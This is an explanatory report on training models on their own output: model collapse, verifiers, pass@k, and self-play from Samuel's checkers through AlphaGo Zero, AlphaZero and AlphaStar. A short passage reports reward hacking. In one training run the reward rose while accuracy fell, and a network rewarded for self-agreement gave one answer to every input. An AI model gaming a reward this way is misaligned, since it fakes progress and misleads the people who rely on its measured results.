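# Self-play and training on a model's own output: unbounded improvement or degradation

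## How a model can be trained on what it produces

Self-training means training an AI model on data that it or an earlier version of it generated. In self-play, the best-known form, a copy of the model plays against it in a game or sets problems for it. So far, self-training has improved some models and degraded others. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero surpassed all human players after learning only from games against itself. In experiments, however, language models trained on their predecessors' text got worse within a few rounds, an effect researchers call model collapse.

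*Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) gives two practical reasons for letting models produce their own training material: expert-written data is scarce and expensive, and a model that already matches people in some field may have little left to learn from their feedback.

### Models, training and the loop

For most purposes here, a generative model is a probability distribution over outputs. A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it, and repeats until the answer is complete, so the same question can get different answers on different tries. A game-playing program does much the same with legal moves. Researchers call a model used this way a policy, meaning a rule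 that gives each possible move or answer a probability. Training changes these probabilities by adjusting the model's internal parameters.

A language model is first pre-trained to predict the next token across a very large body of text, and its distribution comes to resemble that of the text. Fine-tuning continues this training on a narrower, chosen set. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT models on 159 GB of public Python code. The resulting model, Codex, solved 28.8% of 164 hand-written programming problems with one attempt at each, while GPT-3 without that fine-tuning solved none.

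In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own outputs rather than from example answers. A judge gives each output a score (the reward), and training makes high-scoring outputs more probable and low-scoring ones less so. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book on these methods, groups the training that follows pre-training by its source of judgement. Supervised fine-tuning imitates given examples, preference tuning uses scores from a learned model of preferences, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses scores from a program, such as a unit test. Developers call all of this post-training. It accounts for a growing part of the improvement in AI systems, according to *AI Safety Report 2026*, a heise online article on that year's International AI Safety Report.

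A model that trains on its own output repeats a loop in which it generates output, has it selected or scored, and trains on it. Each round is called a generation. The output used for training is synthetic data, as opposed to data from people or measurement. In this report, the verifier is whatever judges the output, including game rules, proof checkers, test suites, other models and people. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, reserve "verifier" for evaluators with guarantees of soundness and call the others judges. The "self" in terms such as "self-improvement" need not mean that the model works alone. Yang and colleagues require only that the loop run without continuing human annotation or correction, so teacher models and outside checkers may still take part.

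The loop comes in three forms, which differ mainly in what happens between generating and training.

In self-play, a model plays against a copy of itself, and the rules of the game determine who wins. The opponent improves along with the model, so the game does not become too easy. With language models, one copy often writes problems (the proposer) and the other answers them (the solver).

When a model is trained on selected outputs, it generates several candidates and only some become training data. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this generate-then-filter and lists filters of very different strength: whether the final answer is correct, whether the text follows written principles, whether most samples agree, or whether the model itself rates the output as good. Reinforcement learning on a model's own answers is also a form of selection, because it weights outputs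 by score instead of keeping or discarding each one.

When a model is trained on unselected outputs, everything it produces becomes training data. Developers may do this on purpose, or by accident when they collect text from the web and some of it came from earlier models.

### One problem, with and without a verifier

Suppose a model solves a certain problem with probability 0.2, and a new model is trained on all of 100 answers drawn from it. Suppose also that the new model gives correct answers in exactly the same proportion as its training data. On average, 20 of the 100 answers are correct, so the new model's expected success rate is still 0.2. But a particular batch may contain 17 or 25 correct answers (the standard deviation of the proportion is √(0.2 × 0.8 / 100) = 0.04). The new model's success rate would then be 0.17 or 0.25, and the next generation would start from that rate.

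Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, analysed this process and simulated it with the same two numbers. Write *n* for the number of samples and P_k for the success probability after *k* generations. Then

$$nP_k \sim \text{Binomial}(n, P_{k-1}), \qquad \mathbb{E}[P_k \mid P_{k-1}] = P_{k-1}.$$

The average share of correct answers across runs stays constant, but the share in a single run drifts. If a batch happens to contain only wrong answers or only correct ones, every later model will produce only that kind. Every run eventually reaches one of these two states, all wrong with probability 0.8 or all correct with probability 0.2, but this can take a long time. With 20 correct answers in the first batch, the bound that Suresh and colleagues derive gives at least a 63% chance that correct answers are still present after 20 generations,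 and larger batches slow the drift further.

Borkar (2025), in *A theoretical basis for model collapse in recursive training*, proves a far more general version of this result, in which a model trained only on its own samples eventually produces just one outcome, determined by chance. If an outside source keeps contributing even a small share of the samples, the models instead fluctuate in the long run around the source's distribution, centred on it but noisier. Both proofs assume that training fits the data almost perfectly. No neural network achieves this, so real training loops have additional errors that the proofs omit.

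An exact verifier can check eight sampled answers and discard the wrong ones. All eight are wrong with probability 0.8⁸ ≈ 0.17, so at least one is correct with probability 0.83. The new model trains only on the correct answers. Under the same assumption of perfect training, its success rate on this problem rises to 1 if any answer passes and stays at 0.2 otherwise, which averages to 0.87. Real training changes probabilities much less in one step, but with the verifier the average change is toward correct answers.

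The verifier marks each answer as right or wrong. This is an external signal, meaning information that enters the loop from outside the model. Discarding data would not be enough by itself. *From Collapse to Improvement*, a 2026 statistical analysis, proves that a filter leaves the expected distribution unchanged if its decisions don't depend on the content of the samples.

A verifier can only choose among answers that the model produces. Chen, Tworek and colleagues show three of their programming problems, which Codex had a 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005 chance of solving with one sample. Eight samples would almost always include a correct program for the easiest problem, but would do so 77% of the time for the middle one and 4% of the time for the hardest. If the probability were exactly zero, no number of samples would include a correct program. A model's coverage is the set of correct answers to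 which it gives enough probability for sampling to find them.

The verifier also has to be right. If the model gives the correct answer with probability 0.2 and one particular wrong answer with probability 0.5, a majority vote over many samples will nearly always select that wrong answer, and training will reinforce it.

Strozzi (2026), in *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*, ran a small experiment with the same mechanism as the example, using an exact checker. A language model with 4 billion parameters saw two input-output examples of a text transformation and wrote eight candidate programs. An interpreter tested the programs on further examples that the model had not seen, and those that passed became the training data for the next generation. On 200 easy tasks kept out of training, the share with at least one correct program among the eight started at about 47%,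 then rose by 6.4 percentage points in one generation and 2.3 in the next. The sizes of these gains are weak evidence about other systems, because the model and test languages were small and the study is a single-author preprint.

### How researchers measure the result

Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct. For one problem with success probability *p* it equals 1 − (1 − p)^k, so the example problem has a pass@1 of 0.2 and a pass@8 of 0.83. In practice *p* is unknown, and putting an estimate of it into that formula gives a biased result. Chen, Tworek and colleagues instead draw *n* samples per problem (200 in their case), count the *c* correct ones, and average over all problems the quantity

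$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

Pass@1 measures how reliable a model is, and pass@k at large *k* approximates its coverage. The two can differ widely. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), a coding model fixed 15.9% of the software issues in a benchmark with one attempt each and 56% with 250. Training can also improve results at small *k* while worsening them at large *k*. In Strozzi's experiment, the trained model did better than the model it started from at *k* = 8, but the starting model did better at *k* = 64 in all four training runs. A claim that a loop improved a model is therefore incomplete unless it specifies *k*.

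The usual measure of playing strength in games is Elo, a relative rating calculated from results between players. A player with rating R_A has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)) against a player with rating R_B, counting a win as 1 and a draw as half, so a player rated 200 points higher is expected to score about 0.76 per game. Only differences between ratings are meaningful, and a rating based on games between versions of one program measures strength relative to those versions. Elo also assumes that strength can be ranked on a single scale, so it misleads when play is non-transitive, meaning that A beats B and B beats C, yet C beats A, as in rock-paper-scissors.

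Any measure used as a training target is open to reward hacking, in which a model raises the measured reward without doing the intended task. Verma reports a run in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) describes a network that was rewarded for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. In the failing runs, the network settled on giving the same answer to every input, so the reward reached its maximum while accuracy fell to chance. In runs that began with the most confident starting model of one design, accuracy on unseen examples stayed far above chance.

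### What "unbounded" can mean

People who speak of unbounded improvement may mean only that the supply of data has no limit, which does not ensure that a model improves. A program can play as many games against itself as its owner can pay for, and a language model can write text indefinitely. The loop without a verifier also has unlimited data, but its expected success stays at 0.2.

A stronger claim is that performance on the trained task keeps rising from generation to generation, without stalling well short of any ceiling the task has. Improvement often cannot continue forever, since a success rate cannot exceed 100% and no chess player can improve on perfect play.

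Growth beyond the trained task is a still stronger form of improvement. A model might practise mathematics and become better at something else, or it might come to solve problems that it could not have solved before in any realistic number of attempts. Strozzi has two terms that capture part of this distinction. "Amplification" brings out answers that the original model could already reach with enough samples, at a pace that does not accelerate. "Compounding" means that the gains accelerate or that the model gets past the original's reach. In their survey of recursive self-improvement, Chen, Wang and Qu instead distinguish improvement against a fixed external evaluator, which they expect to converge, from open-ended improvement, in which the system also changes the criteria by which it improves. Evidence that the supply of games is unlimited does not establish any of these kinds of improvement.

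### What "collapse" can mean

Model collapse is the progressive loss of fidelity and of rare cases when models train on earlier models' output, though definitions differ a good deal. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions, which fall roughly into three families: growing error on real data, distortion of the distribution (lost rare cases, vanishing variety, invented data), and a change in how much additional data helps. Whether a result counts as collapse can depend on the definition. When an image generator's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off, one group of researchers called it collapse because the error had risen at all, and another disagreed because it had not grown without limit.

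The coin-like example above shows the same ambiguity, because the model stays the same on average over many runs even though every single run eventually loses all variety. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) sensibly argues for looking at the single run, since training a large language model many times and averaging the results is too expensive. Experiments also differ in whether each generation's data replaces the earlier data or is added to it, and a result for one setup may not hold for the other.

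Training collapse is a sharp fall in performance during reinforcement learning or self-play, and it can happen within a single run. For models under pressure to reason briefly, *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) defines collapse as accuracy at least 5% below its peak for at least 200 consecutive steps, together with very short reasoning, such as under 500 tokens on a mathematics benchmark. Such failures can be erratic. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), the accuracy of a small Gemma model fell to zero in one run but not in a second run with the same random seeds.

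Entropy collapse concerns the spread of the policy and not its performance. *Offline Exploration-Aware Fine-Tuning for Long-Chain Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) uses the standard definition of entropy, where p_i is the probability of the *i*-th token in the vocabulary:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i.$$

Entropy is highest when all options are equally likely and zero when one is certain. For right versus wrong answers on the example problem, it is 0.72 bits at a success rate of 0.2 and zero at a success rate of 0 or 1. Low entropy is harmless on a problem the model has mastered, but it does damage where the model still needs to find a better answer by chance, because a nearly deterministic policy keeps producing the same answers and the verifier has nothing new to select. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) describes entropy collapse as a policy becoming too deterministic too early, and warns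 of the opposite failure, entropy explosion, in which randomness obscures the learning signal. Entropy is only loosely linked to performance. In the experiments of *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025), models could keep improving without losing entropy, and on most benchmarks entropy was a poor guide to how well a model did.

According to Chen, Wang and Qu, the field's most contested empirical question is whether a model trained on its own output improves indefinitely or degrades. Answering it for a given training loop requires knowing what external signal enters in each generation, how reliable that signal is, and whether performance rises, stalls or falls over many generations, both on the trained task and on others.

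## Self-play in board games, from checkers to AlphaZero (1959–2018)

Board games suit self-play better than almost any other task because the rules are exact, a program can play millions of games without human help, and the final position determines the winner. Programs began learning from games against copies of themselves in the 1950s, but no program that started from the rules alone surpassed the best human players at Go until 2017.

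### Checkers and backgammon

Arthur Samuel wrote the first well-known program of this kind. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, Samuel (1959) reported that a computer could learn, in 8 or 10 hours of playing time, to play better checkers than its programmer. The program looked some moves ahead and scored the positions it reached with a weighted sum of board features. The sum had 16 terms at any one time, which the program picked from 38 candidates, according to the University of Washington's *Game Playing* course slides. Samuel supplied the candidates, and the program had to learn how much weight to give each one and whether that weight should be positive or negative.

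Samuel's checkers program learned partly by self-play. Version A, which changed its weights after every move, played version B, which kept the same weights for a whole game. If A won, B received A's weights. If not, the program changed A's weights at random and tried again. Samuel reported that good amateurs who played against the resulting program called it "tricky but beatable".

Samuel expected the same principles to work in many other situations. After the program won a game against one of America's best players, a false story spread that a computer had solved checkers. Eight years after the first paper, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* described a much improved program that still could not outplay checkers masters. In a draft epilogue, *Some Experiments in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1980), Samuel recalled that the program had learned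 weights quickly at first but that this learning "soon approached a plateau". A later version, which used tables instead of the weighted sum, looked promising until players below master strength discovered its limitations and led it into lines it played very badly.

Samuel concluded that his programs had lacked human explanation, because they were given experts' moves but not the reasoning behind them. His later programs had learned largely from recorded expert games, so their failure is weak evidence about self-play itself. DeepMind later got its best results by removing human knowledge, although Samuel had wanted more of it.

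In the early 1990s Gerald Tesauro of IBM used a neural network in place of a weighted sum in his backgammon program, TD-Gammon. The network estimated the chance of winning from a position. After each move, the program shifted its estimate for the previous position toward its estimate for the new one, a method called temporal-difference learning. At the end of a game, it shifted the last estimate toward the actual result, so over many games the results affected the estimates for earlier and earlier positions. TD-Gammon came close to the best human players, and its success persuaded many researchers that a network could acquire expert judgement by playing against itself.

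The method did less well in other games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017), the *Nature* paper on AlphaGo Zero, notes that the successful earlier self-play programs, including those for backgammon, relied on input features or other components that people had designed. Two Go programs that learned by temporal differences from self-play reached only a weak amateur level. In chess, NeuroChess used temporal-difference learning and won 13% of its games against GnuChess, according to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), the first paper on AlphaZero. A common explanation was that backgammon's dice push a program into varied positions, whereas in chess or Go two copies can keep repeating the same narrow range of play.

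### AlphaGo and its human examples

Plaat (2020) recalls in *Learning to Play* that Go programs had been stuck at around strong amateur level for years, and that specialists expected grandmaster play to be at least ten years away. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one.

AlphaGo used self-play only as a second stage. Its policy network, which proposed moves, first learned to predict the moves of human experts, and reinforcement learning then refined it. A separate value network learned to predict the winner from games that the policy network played against itself. During a match, both networks guided a Monte Carlo tree search, a procedure that builds a tree of possible continuations and explores the promising ones most. The search also used rollouts, quick games that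 a cruder policy plays to the end to see who wins.

For the version that faced Lee Sedol, DeepMind trained the value network on fast games that the full program played against itself, and repeated this step several times. Silver and colleagues describe this procedure as an initial step toward learning from scratch. The match showed that a program could improve beyond the human games it had started from, but left open whether it had needed them.

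### One generation of AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero has a single neural network with parameters θ. The network takes the current and recent board positions and produces a vector *p* of move probabilities and a number *v* between −1 and 1, which estimates whether the player to move will win. Training starts from random parameters, so the network plays its first games at random.

For every move of every game, the program runs a tree search of 1,600 simulations. Each simulation starts from the current position *s* and repeatedly follows the move *a* with the largest value of *Q(s,a) + U(s,a)*. Here *Q* is the average evaluation of the positions that earlier simulations reached through that move, and *U* is a bonus for moves that the network likes or that the search has neglected:

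$$U(s,a) = c_{\text{puct}}\, P(s,a)\, \frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1 + N(s,a)}$$

*P* is the probability the network assigns to a move, *N* counts the visits to that move so far, and the constant c_puct sets how widely the search explores. When a simulation reaches a position not yet in the tree, the network evaluates it, and the program averages the result into *Q* for every move on the path. The search mostly follows *P* at first and relies increasingly on *Q* as simulations accumulate.

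In an invented position with three candidate moves, the network gives the moves probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. The search divides its 1,600 simulations among them as 240, 1,280 and 80, so the second move gets the most visits even though the network gave the first the highest probability. The shares of the visits, written π, are 0.15, 0.80 and 0.05, and they become the training target for the network's probabilities.

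A small difference in evaluation can produce this strong preference if it persists as the search looks deeper. With c_puct = 1, the formula gives a bonus at the end of the search of 0.50 × 40 / 241 ≈ 0.083 for the first move and 0.30 × 40 / 1,281 ≈ 0.009 for the second. If the search has kept *Q + U* about equal for the two moves, the second move's average evaluation is only about 0.07 higher, on a scale from −1 to 1.

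For the first 30 moves of a game, the program then picks each move at random, in proportion to its visits in the search. After that, it always plays the most-visited move. It also mixes random noise, with a weight of one quarter, into the network's probabilities at the root of each search, so that any legal move might be tried. This randomness reduces the risk of entropy collapse.

When the game ends, the rules give the winner, and the program records *z* = +1 or −1 for each position from the point of view of the player to move. Training then adjusts θ to reduce the loss

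$$l = (z - v)^2 - \pi^{\top} \log p + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

The first term penalises wrong predictions of the winner. If the network gave *v* = 0.2 and the player lost, the term is (−1 − 0.2)² = 1.44. The second term penalises move probabilities that differ from the search's. In the example it equals 1.15 with natural logarithms, and it would fall to its minimum of 0.61 if the network's probabilities matched the search's, (0.15, 0.80, 0.05). Its gradient with respect to the network's raw scores for the three moves is *p* − π = (0.35, −0.50, 0.15), so a training step lowers the scores of the first and third moves and raises that of the second. The last term keeps the parameters small to prevent overfitting.

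After every 1,000 training steps, the new network plays 400 games against the best one so far and replaces it if it wins more than 55%. For two equal players, the share of games won has a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points, so the threshold is two standard deviations above chance. Samuel's program had a similar test but required only a single win. The best player then produces the next 25,000 games, and the cycle repeats with a better network guiding the searches.

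Reinforcement learning researchers already had a name for this alternation, policy iteration, which means estimating how good the current policy is, using the estimate to construct a better one, and repeating. Silver and colleagues therefore call the tree search a policy improvement operator. Thomas Anthony, Zheng Tian and David Barber independently developed much the same method and published it in 2017 as expert iteration. They describe the search as a slow expert and the network as a fast apprentice that learns to imitate it, with each improvement in the apprentice making the next expert stronger. They applied the method to Hex, a game in which two players try to connect opposite sides of a board, and Silver and colleagues credit it with improving on the state of the art in that game.

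### The two runs

DeepMind's first training run of AlphaGo Zero lasted about three days and produced 4.9 million games. After 36 hours, the program was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol. After 72 hours, it beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0 under the time controls of the Seoul match, using 4 of Google's TPU chips while AlphaGo Lee used 48. Progress was smooth, and Silver and colleagues saw neither the oscillation nor the forgetting that earlier research had suggested self-play might cause.

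The second run used a network with twice as many layers of the same type, lasted about 40 days and produced 29 million games. In a tournament between programs, the resulting program reached an Elo rating of 5,185, compared with 3,739 for AlphaGo Lee and 3,144 for AlphaGo Fan, the version that beat Fan Hui. DeepMind also entered the trained network without any search, playing the move to which it assigned the highest probability, and it rated 3,055. Search therefore still added 2,130 points after the network had trained on all those games of searched moves. Because search always played better than the network alone, the network kept improving by imitating it.

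After three hours of training, the network played greedily for captures, much as human beginners do. It found standard corner sequences that professionals play, and later dropped some of them for previously unknown variations. It learned ladders only much later in training, although these long capturing sequences are among the first things human beginners learn. In DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) concluded that the technique was "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge" and hoped to use similar techniques for structured problems such as protein folding.

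### Did human data hold the program back?

To compare self-play with learning from human examples, DeepMind trained a network of the same design to predict expert moves from an archive of games on the KGS server. This network was better at first, and it remained better at predicting professionals' moves and the winners of their games. Yet the self-taught program could beat it within the first 24 hours of training. Predicting a strong human's move is evidently a different skill from choosing the best move, and a network could learn only the first directly from the archive.

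This comparison is between imitation and self-play, so it does not show whether starting from human games would make a self-play program weaker. AlphaGo Master provides a closer test because it used the same learning algorithm and network design as AlphaGo Zero but started from human data. Master beat top professionals 60–0 online in January 2017. It rated 4,858 in the tournament and lost a 100-game match to AlphaGo Zero by 89 to 11. But Master also used handcrafted input features and rollouts, so the result does not isolate the effect of the human games.

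The 100–0 score against AlphaGo Lee is even harder to interpret, because much of the margin may come from a better network. Silver and colleagues trained four network designs on one fixed set of self-play games. Using a residual network, a more modern design, raised playing strength by over 600 Elo points, and merging the policy and value networks into one added about another 600. AlphaGo Lee had neither improvement. The two gains come from a different tournament and need not add up exactly, but they are large compared with the 1,446-point gap between AlphaGo Lee and the final AlphaGo Zero. The experiments do establish that human games were unnecessary for superhuman play, and that a program that only imitated them ended up weaker.

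The program also relied on information from outside the model, though none of it was knowledge of good play. It had the exact rules and the scoring method, its network was laid out to match the 19 × 19 board, and its training used the fact that a Go position keeps its meaning when rotated or reflected. DeepMind also tuned the search settings with a network from a preliminary run, and tuned them again before the longer run.

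### AlphaZero

AlphaZero dropped most of the parts that were specific to Go. It estimates the expected result instead of the probability of winning, because chess and shogi (Japanese chess) allow draws. It doesn't use symmetry, since pawns only move forward, and it keeps nearly all its settings the same across games. Self-play always uses the latest network, even if that network hasn't beaten its predecessor, so progress did not depend on selecting the best generation.

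DeepMind published the first AlphaZero results in December 2017, from 100-game matches at one minute per move. The final evaluation, with longer games, appeared in *Science* a year later. *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) summarises it. AlphaZero played Stockfish in chess, Elmo in shogi and AlphaGo Zero in Go. Stockfish and Elmo had won computer championships in their games. The 2017 Go match used the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days.

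| Game | Opponent | 2017 preprint, 100 games | 2018 evaluation | Training time (2018) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 28 wins, 72 draws, no losses | 155 wins, 839 draws, 6 losses | about 9 hours |
| Shogi | Elmo | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses | won 91.2% of games | about 12 hours |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero | 60 wins, 40 losses | won 61% of games | about 13 days |

The first chess match was open to doubt because its fixed time per move and its Stockfish settings differed from those of a normal tournament. The later evaluation gave each program three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, and ran Stockfish on the hardware used in its world championship. AlphaZero also won matches starting from common human openings, and matches against a newer version of Stockfish and one with a strong opening book. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions per second, compared with 60 million for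 Stockfish.

The training times reflect how much hardware DeepMind could use at once, and are a poor measure of how efficiently the program learned. In the 2017 runs, 5,000 TPUs generated the games, and the chess program played 44 million training games in nine hours. Nine hours on 5,000 chips is about five years on one.

DeepMind wrote that AlphaZero could master three games and "potentially any perfect information game", meaning one in which both players see everything. Some earlier coverage had made less careful claims. In an article on AlphaGo's new learning method, Nautilus wrote that there was "no telling how good a self-starting computer program can get".

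### Why the loop improved

A model that trains on all of its own output, without a verifier, stays the same on average but drifts. AlphaGo Zero also trained only on its own games, keeping just the most recent 500,000, but its play improved for 40 days because it had two kinds of external signal.

One is the result of each game, which the rules determine without error. A network that overrates some type of position will therefore keep losing from it, and those losses will appear in the training data. To save time, DeepMind had the program resign when its evaluation fell below a threshold, but resigning every such game would have hidden any mistakes in the evaluation. DeepMind therefore had the program play 10% of games to the end, and set the threshold so that fewer than 5% of resigned games could still have been won.

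The rules also determine exactly which position follows from each move, so the search can examine consequences that the network did not predict and include its conclusions in the training target. AlphaGo Zero gets a corrected probability distribution for every move as well as the game's result, whereas the usual signal in language-model training with a checker is one verdict on a complete answer. These move-by-move corrections also distinguish it from TD-Gammon and Samuel's program, which searched or compared positions but used the outcome to train only their evaluation. Errors in the search do limited harm as long as its choices are better than the network's on average, and the games it produces provide a check.

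Self-play also provides a suitable opponent. A game between equal players has the most uncertain outcome, so its result carries one bit of information, compared with an average of 0.08 bits against an opponent that wins 99% of the time. A copy of the program is an equal opponent at every stage, from random play upward. Since one side's loss is the other's win, even a game between two beginners produces a winner to learn from. By contrast, a language model that never solves a problem gets no correct answer to train on. This is a serious obstacle to reproducing the board-game results elsewhere, although DeepMind's AlphaProof later applied a related method to mathematics, with a proof checker in place of the game rules.

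### Was the improvement unbounded?

However many games a program plays against itself, it cannot improve beyond perfect play, and in chess that limit may already be affecting the results. Players have long believed that perfect play leads to a draw. In 1,000 games against Stockfish, AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew 839. With draws counted as half, it scored 57.45%, an Elo advantage of only about 52 points. Silver and colleagues note that frequent draws compress the Elo scale in chess. The draws make a stronger program's advantage harder to see, but they do not prove that either program plays perfectly.

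Even before programs reach perfect play, returns to computing power diminish. In 2021 Andy Jones trained many AlphaZero-style programs on small Hex boards, where researchers can compare them with perfect play. Their Elo ratings rose roughly with the logarithm of training compute until play was perfect, and larger boards needed more compute for the same level. He also found that training and search during play could substitute for each other. Oren Neumann and Claudius Gros later reported that the strength of AlphaZero programs in Connect Four and Pentago grew as a power of compute. If strength is proportional to *C* raised to the power α, each tenfold increase in compute *C* adds 400α Elo points, so each further gain of that size takes ten times as much compute as the last.

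These are small games, and nobody knows how far from perfect play AlphaGo Zero was when DeepMind stopped the run. The 40-day run is evidence that self-play with an exact verifier can keep improving a system for a long time, but it cannot show that the improvement would have continued at a useful rate.

The gains were also limited to the game each system trained on. DeepMind used the same AlphaZero algorithm for chess, shogi and Go, but trained a separate instance for each game from random parameters. Silver and colleagues acknowledged that AI systems could master specific skills and still fail at "even slightly modified tasks".

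The ratings have a narrower meaning than the word "superhuman" suggests. AlphaGo Zero's rating of 5,185 is based on results against a particular set of programs, most of them other versions of AlphaGo. Within that set, the ratings predicted results well. AlphaGo Zero's 327-point lead over AlphaGo Master implied a score of 87%, and it won their match 89–11. But a rating doesn't reflect a weakness that none of the rated opponents exploits, and researchers later found strategies that far weaker players could use to beat superhuman Go programs.

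## Games in which playing oneself was not enough (2019–2024)

AlphaZero reached superhuman play in chess, shogi and Go by playing only against its own latest version. This method works only if a version that beats its predecessor also does better against other opponents. That assumption failed in StarCraft and seven-player Diplomacy, so researchers added human games, specially trained opponents or both. The assumption also held less well in Go than the ratings had suggested.

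### Cycles and averages

If a rock-paper-scissors program starts by always playing rock, and each new version is trained only to beat the last, the next versions will play paper, then scissors, then rock again, in an endless cycle. Each version beats its predecessor in every game, so a rating based on those games would keep rising, even though the fourth version is identical to the first. *AlphaStar* (2019), DeepMind's post about its StarCraft program, identifies this as the best-known drawback of self-play: an agent can keep improving while forgetting how to beat its earlier versions.

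In 1951 George Brown proposed a remedy called fictitious play, in which each new move is the best response to the average of all past moves. If the past moves are *R* rocks, *P* papers and *S* scissors, rock scores a total of *S − P* points against them, paper scores *R − S* and scissors scores *P − R*. A player who starts with one rock, and switches moves whenever two are tied for best, plays paper twice, then scissors three times, then rock three times, and so on. After 12 rounds the player has played 4 rocks, 5 papers and 3 scissors. After 300 the counts are 100, 101 and 99, and the best reply to that mix gains only 1/300 of a point per game. The moves still cycle, but their average approaches one third each. Because the latest move alone is as easy to beat as ever, a player has to choose at random in the average proportions to benefit from the method.

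At a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by changing strategy alone. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is for both players to choose at random, playing each move with probability one third. In two-player zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss, the players' average strategies in fictitious play always converge to an equilibrium. Even an opponent who knows a player's equilibrium strategy in such a game cannot gain more on average than the game's value, which is zero in rock-paper-scissors. A strategy's exploitability is how much more than this value a perfect opponent could gain against it.

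These guarantees do not extend to games in general. With three or more players, or when players share interests, a game may have several equilibria whose strategies are incompatible with one another. Driving on the left and driving on the right are both equilibria, but a driver who has learned one perfectly is dangerous among people who follow the other. Even for two-player zero-sum games, the proofs assume exact best responses, which a neural network can only approximate.

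### The shape of real games

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, offered an explanation for why AlphaZero avoided cycles even though they are easy to construct. They picture a game's strategies as a spinning top, with skill as its height and the amount of cycling at each level of skill as its width. When two very weak or two very strong players meet, the more skilled one usually wins. In the wide middle, many styles beat and lose to one another without any being better overall.

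"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" (2020) proves that Go has a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies of intermediate skill, each of which beats the one before. Each player can use its own half of the board to signal about 1,000 bits of information before the game is decided. Strategies can therefore exchange identity numbers, look up in a shared table which of them should win, and then play out that result. The table can contain any pattern of wins and losses, including a cycle of this length. Nobody would play this way, so the proof does not show that training will encounter such long cycles.

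For a more practical test, Czarnecki and colleagues sampled roughly 1,000 players per game, mostly tree-search programs with different search depths and random seeds. They simulated learning with a population of fixed size, at each step replacing its oldest member with the weakest player that beat the population on average. Small populations cycled without reaching the strongest players. Above a critical size, which depended on the game, almost all runs reached them. The spinning-top shape appeared in all the real games they tried, although some were tiny versions, such as Go on a 3 × 3 board.

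Records of human play have the same shape. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) found it in games from two online chess servers. *JiangJun* (2023) found it in more than 10,000 games of xiangqi, or Chinese chess, where cycling was strongest at middle ratings and faded at higher and lower ones.

On this view, a program needs varied opponents only while it is in the wide part of the top. Tree search or imitation of good players can start it above that part, where its latest version may be an adequate opponent on its own. AlphaZero used tree search at every move. Such search is impractical in StarCraft because the game has hidden information and far too many possible actions.

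### AlphaStar and its league

StarCraft II is a real-time strategy game in which two players gather resources, build armies of different units and try to destroy each other's buildings. Players see only what is near their own units and choose among about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step. Unit types counter one another much as in rock-paper-scissors. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes how DeepMind trained AlphaStar to play the game.

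The program first learned to predict human moves from 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%. Imitation alone placed it above 84% of human players. The recordings also solved an exploration problem. A program that has learned to fight with ground units does worse when it first builds aircraft, because it doesn't yet know how to use them, so reinforcement learning alone would train it to stop building aircraft before it learned to use them well. DeepMind therefore used human play throughout training. It penalized the program whenever its action probabilities moved away from those of the imitation policy, and in some games rewarded it for following a build order taken from a human game.

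The opponents came from a league of 12 agents in training and frozen copies of their earlier versions, almost 900 players by the end. Three main agents, one for each of the game's playable races, trained to beat everyone. They played 35% of their games against current main agents and 50% against past players, chosen so that the hardest opponents came up most often. The chance that agent *A* meets past player *B* was

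$$\frac{f(\Pr[A \text{ beats } B])}{\sum_C f(\Pr[A \text{ beats } C])}, \qquad f(x) = (1-x)^p.$$

With *p* = 2 and three past players that the agent beats 90%, 50% and 10% of the time, it would face them in about 1%, 23% and 76% of these games. Under plain fictitious play, it would face each in a third of the games and learn nothing from most games against the easiest player. The agent played the remaining 15% of games against older versions that it could no longer beat and against strong exploiters.

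The other nine agents in the league were exploiters. Three, the main exploiters, trained against the main agents solely to find their weaknesses. The other six looked for strategies that no player in the league could beat. DeepMind regularly reset the main exploiters, and sometimes the other six, to the imitation policy so that they would look for new weaknesses. DeepMind compares the exploiters to a friend who helps someone practise by attacking that person's weak points and does not care about winning in general.

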